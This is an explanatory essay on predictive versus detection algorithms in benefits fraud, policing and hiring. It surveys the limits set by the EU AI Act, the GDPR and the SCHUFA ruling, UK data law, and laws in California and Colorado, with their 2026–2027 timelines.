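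Defenders of prediction reply that such categories are crude, that well-organised groups lobby to be included, and that governments seldom check whether the rules work. Wang and colleagues answer that governments could check, and that simple formulas are often about as accurate as machine learning. They also suggest allocating scarce opportunities, such as university places, at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They don't recommend this for bail, because defendants in similar situations should get similar treatment.

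The presumption does have a weakness, as the reply about human judgment shows. If only models have to be tested, an office can avoid the test by going back to caseworkers whose predictions are worse. It would be better to require any institution that decides people's futures by prediction to show that its method works, whether or not it uses software.

### The case for predicting places

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in its July 2026 assessment that predictive policing "holds promise" if police use it carefully, confirm that it works and add the right safeguards. Its main argument is that crime clusters in a few places, and it relies on the evidence for hot-spot policing. It describes the results of other applications as more mixed.

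This is reasonable, but that evidence shows only that police can reduce crime by going where there is a lot of it, not that an algorithm finds better places than a map of last year's crimes. The Los Angeles trial is mildly encouraging because officers made more arrests in the areas the algorithm picked, but that doesn't show that crime fell.

Forecasting places avoids the objection that a computer has branded a particular person a future criminal, but most of the other objections still apply. Recorded crime is still a proxy for actual crime, and feedback loops are a particular problem for place forecasts. Contesting the forecast may be even harder, because someone who lives on a heavily patrolled street has no individual decision to appeal. R Street's conditions amount to requiring proof of benefit, which is close to what Wang and colleagues want for predictions about people.

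### Five rules for one benefits agency

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, has used an algorithm since 2010 to look for fraud. Tweakers' *Amnesty dient klacht in tegen 'discriminerend' Frans risicoanalysealgoritme*, a Dutch news report, says the algorithm gives each of 32 million recipients a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score makes an investigation more likely. A low income, unemployment and the share of income spent on rent affect the score. Amnesty and fourteen other organisations have asked France's Council of State to end the algorithm's use.

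Suppose a smaller agency has a similar score, which estimates how likely each claim is to be wrong. It could investigate the people with the highest scores, phone them and offer to correct any mistakes, or ignore individual scores and check more claims in districts with many past errors. Five possible rules differ on which of these options they allow.

| Rule | Investigate the highest scorers | Phone them to offer help | Check more claims in certain districts |
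|---|---|---|---|
| Ban prediction in welfare | No | No | No |
| Ban punitive uses, allow supportive ones | No | Yes, if no penalty can follow | No |
| Allow predictions about places but not persons | No | No | Yes |
| Require proof of benefit | After a successful trial | After a successful trial | After a successful trial |
| Allow detection if a person verifies the fact before acting | Only if an investigation doesn't count as acting | Probably, as a call does little harm | No, because it identifies no particular claim |

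All five rules would let the agency check claims at random and let an officer query a claim that conflicts with an employer's record of the person's wages. Amnesty explicitly allows the second kind of check, but wants agencies to test whether it burdens some groups more than others.

A ban by domain is the simplest rule to enforce, but it can mean finding far fewer wrong claims. If 1% of 100,000 claims are wrong and the agency has time for 2,140 thorough investigations, it will find about 21 wrong claims by selecting at random. It will find about 160 if it investigates people flagged by the model in the opening example, whose flags are right 7.5% of the time. With a model like Rotterdam's, the agency would lose almost nothing by switching to random checks. Random checks also spread the burden evenly and let the agency estimate how common errors are.

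The rule against punitive uses depends on separating support from punishment, which is hard to do. An officer who phones to help a claimant may discover that the claimant owes the agency €3,000. Unless the agency stops officers who offer help from passing this on to investigators, the call also serves as an investigation.

Systems meant to help people can also seriously harm those they leave out. EFE's *Amnistía Internacional pide vetar el uso de la perfilación de riesgo*, a Spanish news-agency report, names two such systems on Amnesty's list: VioGén, which Spain uses in protecting victims of gender violence, and Sisbén, which Colombia uses to find people eligible for social programmes. If a system like VioGén wrongly scores a woman as safe, she may lose police protection when she needs it. Banning the system wouldn't necessarily protect her, because the police would still have to decide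 whom to guard.

Allowing predictions about places but not people would be odd in this case. An honest claimant would face an investigation because her neighbours had made mistakes, and she could do nothing about it except move. If the districts were small enough, one might be a single block of flats. The rule makes more sense when predictions are used to offer help, as with the school-level model that researchers tested in Wisconsin.

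Requiring proof of benefit is the most flexible rule, but somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. An agency that counts only the money it recovers will overlook the honest people whose payments it delayed. A successful trial could also justify using a factor like how far students live from their parents, which DUO used and which predicts misuse and singles out students with a migration background. The rule should therefore also limit which facts a model may use, even if they improve its accuracy.

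The effect of the rule that allows only verified detection depends on what "acting" means. If it means only stopping payments, the agency can still investigate people because of their scores, and the rule changes little. If it includes opening an investigation, the agency first needs evidence about the claim, such as a conflicting wage record, and the rule comes close to Amnesty's. This stricter version causes no problem for mammograms, because a second radiologist can check the same image.

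For a benefits agency, the strict version seems the best place to start. The agency would rely on conflicting records and random checks, which all five rules allow, and would add a score only if a trial showed that it found many more wrong claims without singling out a protected group. Adding a score would depart from the strict rule, so the agency should have to justify it publicly.

### Can a prediction pass as detection?

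A rule that restricted systems labeled "prediction" more than those labeled "detection" would be easy to evade. A developer could change the question from "Will this person commit fraud next year?" to "Does this person's claim contain fraud now?" and keep the same variables, and the system would probably still give the same people high scores.

Amnesty International treats a system as risk profiling, whatever its label, if it relies on characteristics people share rather than on what the individual did. It contrasts credit cards with welfare. A bank compares a payment with the cardholder's own habits, so an unusual time or place may mean someone has stolen the card. A welfare agency that looks for anomalies often compares a household with a norm for the whole population, so a family with unusual living arrangements looks suspicious without having done anything.

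A system is detecting something if the fact in question could have produced the evidence. A tumour changes a mammogram, a theft changes the pattern of spending, and an undeclared job shows up in an employer's records. Spending half your income on rent doesn't result from cheating on a claim, and plenty of honest people do it. This is a better test than whether the system relies on resemblance to other people, which can't be the whole test because software that reads mammograms also learns from other women's images.

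Many real models would mix both kinds of evidence. An inspector could remove the background facts, run the model again and see which flags remain. If most disappear, the agency has been profiling people, even if it calls the system a detection tool.

Even evidence that passes this test needs checking. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared each person's benefit claims with their own tax records and still got the debts wrong. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders are in breach* (2026) lists Robodebt as an example of risk profiling, although the scheme looks more like the record-matching that the full report allows. A detection-only rule would not have stopped Robodebt unless it also required officials to get payslips before demanding money.

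Detection can also be mislabeled as prediction. According to R Street, an influential 2013 RAND Corporation guide to predictive policing includes methods for identifying who committed a past crime. A ban that used the guide's definition would cover software that helps detectives solve a burglary.

Employers could get around a rule that allows only detection by claiming to measure something about the applicant today. Narayanan describes hiring tools that assess applicants' personalities from video interviews. One of them, Retorio, gave the same video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An employer who rejects someone over that score is predicting how she would do the job, even if the tool's maker says it only detects her present personality. The employer should therefore have to meet the standard for predictions.

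## What limits does the law set on prediction and detection?

Under most current law, the field in which a system is used, the amount of human involvement and the word "solely" usually matter more than whether the system predicts or detects. The main exception is crime. In hiring, for example, the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, classes AI as high-risk, so an employer whose software predicts an applicant's job performance will have the same duties as one whose software claims to detect the applicant's personality.

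### The ban on predicting crimes from a profile

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, for example to judge their finances or reliability. Recital 42 links the ban to the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on a prediction drawn from their nationality, debts, number of children or type of car.

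Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* includes an exception for AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

A police force would therefore break the law if it used only residents' debts, addresses and cars to rank them by how likely they were to commit crimes. It would probably still break the law if an officer approved every name, because the exception requires facts about a crime as well as human involvement. "Solely" refers here to the evidence behind the prediction, whereas in data-protection law it means that no human was involved in the decision.

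The law is less clear about how much the facts must affect the score. A developer could add one old police report to fifty background variables and argue that the score is no longer based solely on a profile.

### A re-offending score

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page classes re-offending scores as high-risk rather than banned, so they are lawful under conditions. Its examples include scores for young suspects in police detention, prisoners and people seeking parole. The Commission reasons that verifiable facts already link these people to a crime, because a court has convicted them or the police have detained them on suspicion.

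By this reasoning, the ban would not have helped Eric Loomis. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer, which a court can verify, but his plea doesn't verify COMPAS's estimate of what he would do after his release. The reasoning is weaker still for a suspect, who may turn out to be innocent of the crime that supposedly justifies scoring him.

The ban mostly protects people who are not suspected of anything. That protection is worth having, but courts and prisons use risk tools on defendants and offenders, so the ban does not cover most of those tools.

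Even for people without a criminal record, the boundary isn't obvious. The Commission's high-risk examples also include a system that monitors online posts and flags users for possible extremist affiliation. The Commission describes the system as predicting people's "likely future behaviour" and explains why this doesn't break the Act's separate ban on social scoring, but not why the ban on predicting crimes wouldn't apply. One possible reason is that belonging to an extremist group isn't always a crime.

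### A map of likely burglaries

A forecast that burglaries are likely in a certain neighbourhood next week is neither banned nor high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) covers only risk assessments of natural persons, and *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) places location-based forecasts outside it in principle. The Commission leaves them off the high-risk list too, if the system doesn't link them to identifiable people. If the software also predicts who will commit the burglaries, it is at least high-risk, and banned if it relies solely on profiles.

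Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Oddly, it doesn't apply to crime maps, although the best-known models of these feedback loops are about them. Police still have to obey discrimination and data-protection law when they act on a forecast, but the AI Act gives residents of heavily patrolled streets no new protection.

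### The high-risk list

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, test the system's accuracy, keep documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

The Commission's examples fall on both sides of the line between prediction and detection.

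| | High-risk | Not on the Annex III list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether an offender will re-offend; whether a woman will be a victim of domestic violence; how likely a life-insurance applicant is to die | Where burglaries are likely; where road accidents are likely |
| Detection | Forged signatures and altered videos that police may use as evidence; signs of fraud in a benefit application | Gunshots; weapons; child sexual abuse material online |

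The law regulates a system that detects forged signatures more strictly than one that forecasts burglaries, because a mistake about a signature could help convict somebody. The Commission's test is whether the system affects a particular person's rights. That test is reasonable, but it doesn't cover whether anybody can check the system's output.

Software that reads mammograms will usually be high-risk as well, through the EU's rules on medical devices. Software used to invite people to screenings can also be high-risk. It is on the list of high-risk uses if it evaluates whether people are eligible for a mammogram, but not if it only identifies those who need preventive care.

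A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, such as checking that a probation officer has filled in every box on a form. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to *High-risk AI systems* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's examples are not binding, and some may change. The Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) in May and promised the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

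### A fraud flag

The rules for AI that flags fraud depend on who uses it and whom it concerns. Annex III makes credit scoring high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank can look for stolen cards without taking on the high-risk duties. The exemption is narrow, however. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a credit-scoring system stays high-risk under the draft guidelines even if it can also help detect fraud. To use the exemption, the bank would need a separate system whose purpose is to detect fraud.

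The Commission treats software that police use to analyse suspicious transactions for money laundering as outside the high-risk list. The software becomes high-risk if the police add personal data and it starts to assess the account holder's characteristics. The law follows the line between prediction and detection most clearly here, because a money transfer has already happened and investigators can trace it.

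A benefits office has no such exemption. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system that flags sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler then decides whether each claim is fraudulent. A flagged application can be scrutinised further, delayed or suspended before the handler has found anything. Amsterdam's Smart Check would be high-risk on this reading, despite its three layers of human review.

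The same page includes a system that uses demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict how likely an applicant for social housing or unemployment benefit is to commit fraud. The Commission treats this as high-risk, provided it isn't social scoring. The ban would apply to a police force that made a similar prediction about someone nobody suspected, based on a profile alone. This difference is hard to defend from the applicant's point of view, since losing her home may be worse than a visit from the police.

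Private insurers get more freedom. The Commission says that software that checks whether health-insurance claims are valid falls outside the Act's high-risk category for insurance, which covers only risk assessment and pricing. A European insurer could therefore probably use something like Cigna's PxDx without having to meet the duties for high-risk systems. PxDx might not even count as AI, because the Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules people wrote. For the same reason, the Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

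### What Article 14 requires of overseers

Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
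- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

These are sensible duties, and they would have helped the Allegheny screeners, who needed to notice that a database query had returned zeros. But Article 14 covers only reviewers who trust the software too much, not those who override it and do worse, like most of the judges in Angelova's study. An agency can meet the requirements without testing whether its reviewers improve its decisions. The Act also doesn't set a minimum time per case, although an overseer with six minutes can't use most of these powers.

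The requirement to interpret output correctly is harder to meet than it looks when the output is a prediction. A judge can learn in training that a score of 8 means a 60% chance of re-arrest, but not whether 60% of the people she jailed with that score would have been re-arrested if released.

The Act's strictest human check applies to detection. When software identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This makes sense because people can compare a face with a photograph, but judges can't check a prediction against what a defendant will later do. Unfortunately, EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, even though a wrong match in policing can put somebody in a cell.

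### The new dates

None of these high-risk duties applies in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as re-offending scores and benefit-fraud flags, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late, and the EU concluded that keeping the old date would make compliance too expensive. The regulation did not postpone the ban in Article 5(1)(d).

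Systems already in use get more time to comply. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once it significantly changes the tool's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, but a private employer could keep using an old tool indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even when they are needed to fix a fault.

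One part of the Omnibus should help auditors now because it lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could lead to discrimination or other serious harm. They must first show that other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The regulation mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, so the EU had feedback loops in mind. But it doesn't require anyone not covered by the high-risk rules to look for bias.

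### When a score is already a decision

Until the high-risk duties begin, Europeans depend mainly on data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human step in.

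Article 22 of the GDPR applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning, and to detection as well as prediction. If a European agency had run Michigan's MiDAS system, its fully automated fraud findings would have needed one of the article's exceptions. The article might not have covered findings in which staff played some part, although many of those were wrong too.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to avoid the law in that way. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

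The Court held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court's judges also worried that customers would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank usually wouldn't know. CK's right to an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet builds on this ruling.

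Courts must now decide when a person draws strongly on a score, and how often the person agrees with the score is a poor guide. The judge in the Dane County trial agreed with most of the tool's recommendations even when she hadn't seen them. (The GDPR wouldn't govern a criminal court, since a separate EU directive covers police and criminal justice.) A lender could gather similar evidence by hiding the score from a random group of its loan officers, but it has little reason to, since the result might show that the score was determining its decisions.

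A fraud flag usually leads to an investigation before anyone refuses a benefit, so whether the flag itself has a significant effect on the claimant depends on how the agency responds. The effect is obviously significant if the agency suspends payments as soon as the flag appears, but probably not if an officer only compares two documents and closes the case.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes this change as part of the biggest divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the law used to prohibit significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions,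 and now generally permits them with safeguards. An organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene.

Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) notes that the older, stricter approach still applies where a decision uses special category data. Special category data includes data about health, ethnicity and religion. A lender that uses only income and payment history can therefore automate its refusals more freely than a life insurer that uses medical records.

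The new rules cover decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", which is a better test than whether a human took part at all. Approving denials in 1.2 seconds each would surely not count as meaningful involvement. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance. The *SCHUFA* judgment came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

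The UK has no equivalent of Article 5(1)(d), and the government has been investing in crime prediction. In August 2025 it announced £4 million for the first phase of an interactive map that would show where crime is likely in England and Wales. It wants the map running by 2030, and the EU's ban wouldn't cover it. Earlier in 2025 Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether data could identify people likely to commit murder. The ministry said the project was research and used data only on people with at least one conviction. Under the Commission's reasoning, those convictions might also keep such a model outside the EU's ban.

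### The United States

No federal statute in the United States restricts predictive AI in general, so the strictest limits on police forecasts come from cities. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was based, began using the company's software in 2011 and banned predictive policing in June 2020. The city council can lift the ban, but only if it finds that the technology is supported by peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias.

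New Orleans and Oakland adopted bans soon afterwards. Oakland's covers forecasts about places as well as people, and in this respect it goes further than the AI Act. But it doesn't cover software that only maps past crimes, so officers can still use a map of last month's burglaries to decide where to patrol. The Baltimore simulations suggest that such maps lead to feedback loops too.

California has focused on employers and other businesses. Its privacy agency's rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Businesses will then have to notify people before using the software, and give them a limited right to opt out and access to information about how it worked. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Human involvement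 counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

In 2026 the legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) reports that the bill stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must arrange a human review, notify the worker and give access to the data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025 over what he called "overly broad restrictions", according to HR Dive. He had until September 30 to sign or veto the 2026 bills. Those he signed take effect on January 1, 2027 unless they set another date, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are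 Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the replacement, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. The new law applies from January 1, 2027 to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says it focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review instead of the old law's broader governance duties.

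Colorado's new AI law will entitle people to disclosures after an "adverse outcome". According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), that includes a materially worse price as well as reduced access to a service. This would cover a market trader whose lender approves him at a very high interest rate. The start date depends on the state attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time.

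These laws differ most in how automated a decision must be before they apply. An office where someone quickly approves whatever the software recommends would be treated differently under each law.

| Rule | When it applies | Does a quick human approval avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The system's purpose is on the list | No |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, or the decider draws strongly on someone else's score | Probably not |
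| UK data-protection law | No human is meaningfully involved | Probably not |
| California privacy rules | Software replaces or substantially replaces the human decision | No, unless the person really reviews it |
| California SB 947 | The employer relies solely on software, with further duties if it relies primarily on it | Perhaps the ban, but not the further duties |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The software materially influences the decision | No |

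The condition that triggers Colorado's law is harder to avoid than those of the other American laws, but it may also be hard to prove. Researchers couldn't tell whether Wisconsin's dropout score had influenced anyone, and a rejected borrower would have far less evidence to work with.

### Has anyone enforced these rules?

Companies that break the EU's ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement of Article 5 and described supervision as highly fragmented. Perhaps police forces have avoided systems that rely solely on profiles, or perhaps nobody has looked for violations, since people who aren't suspects can't easily find out that the police have scored them.

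Data-protection authorities have done more. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why its software had rejected credit-card applications from people with good credit. The applicants knew the company had turned them down, so they could ask why.

Colorado can't enforce its law yet. The AI company xAI sued over the original act, and LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that a court order suspending enforcement also covers the act's replacement. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state has finished its rules. Companies may therefore have to comply from January 1, 2027, before the state can enforce the law.
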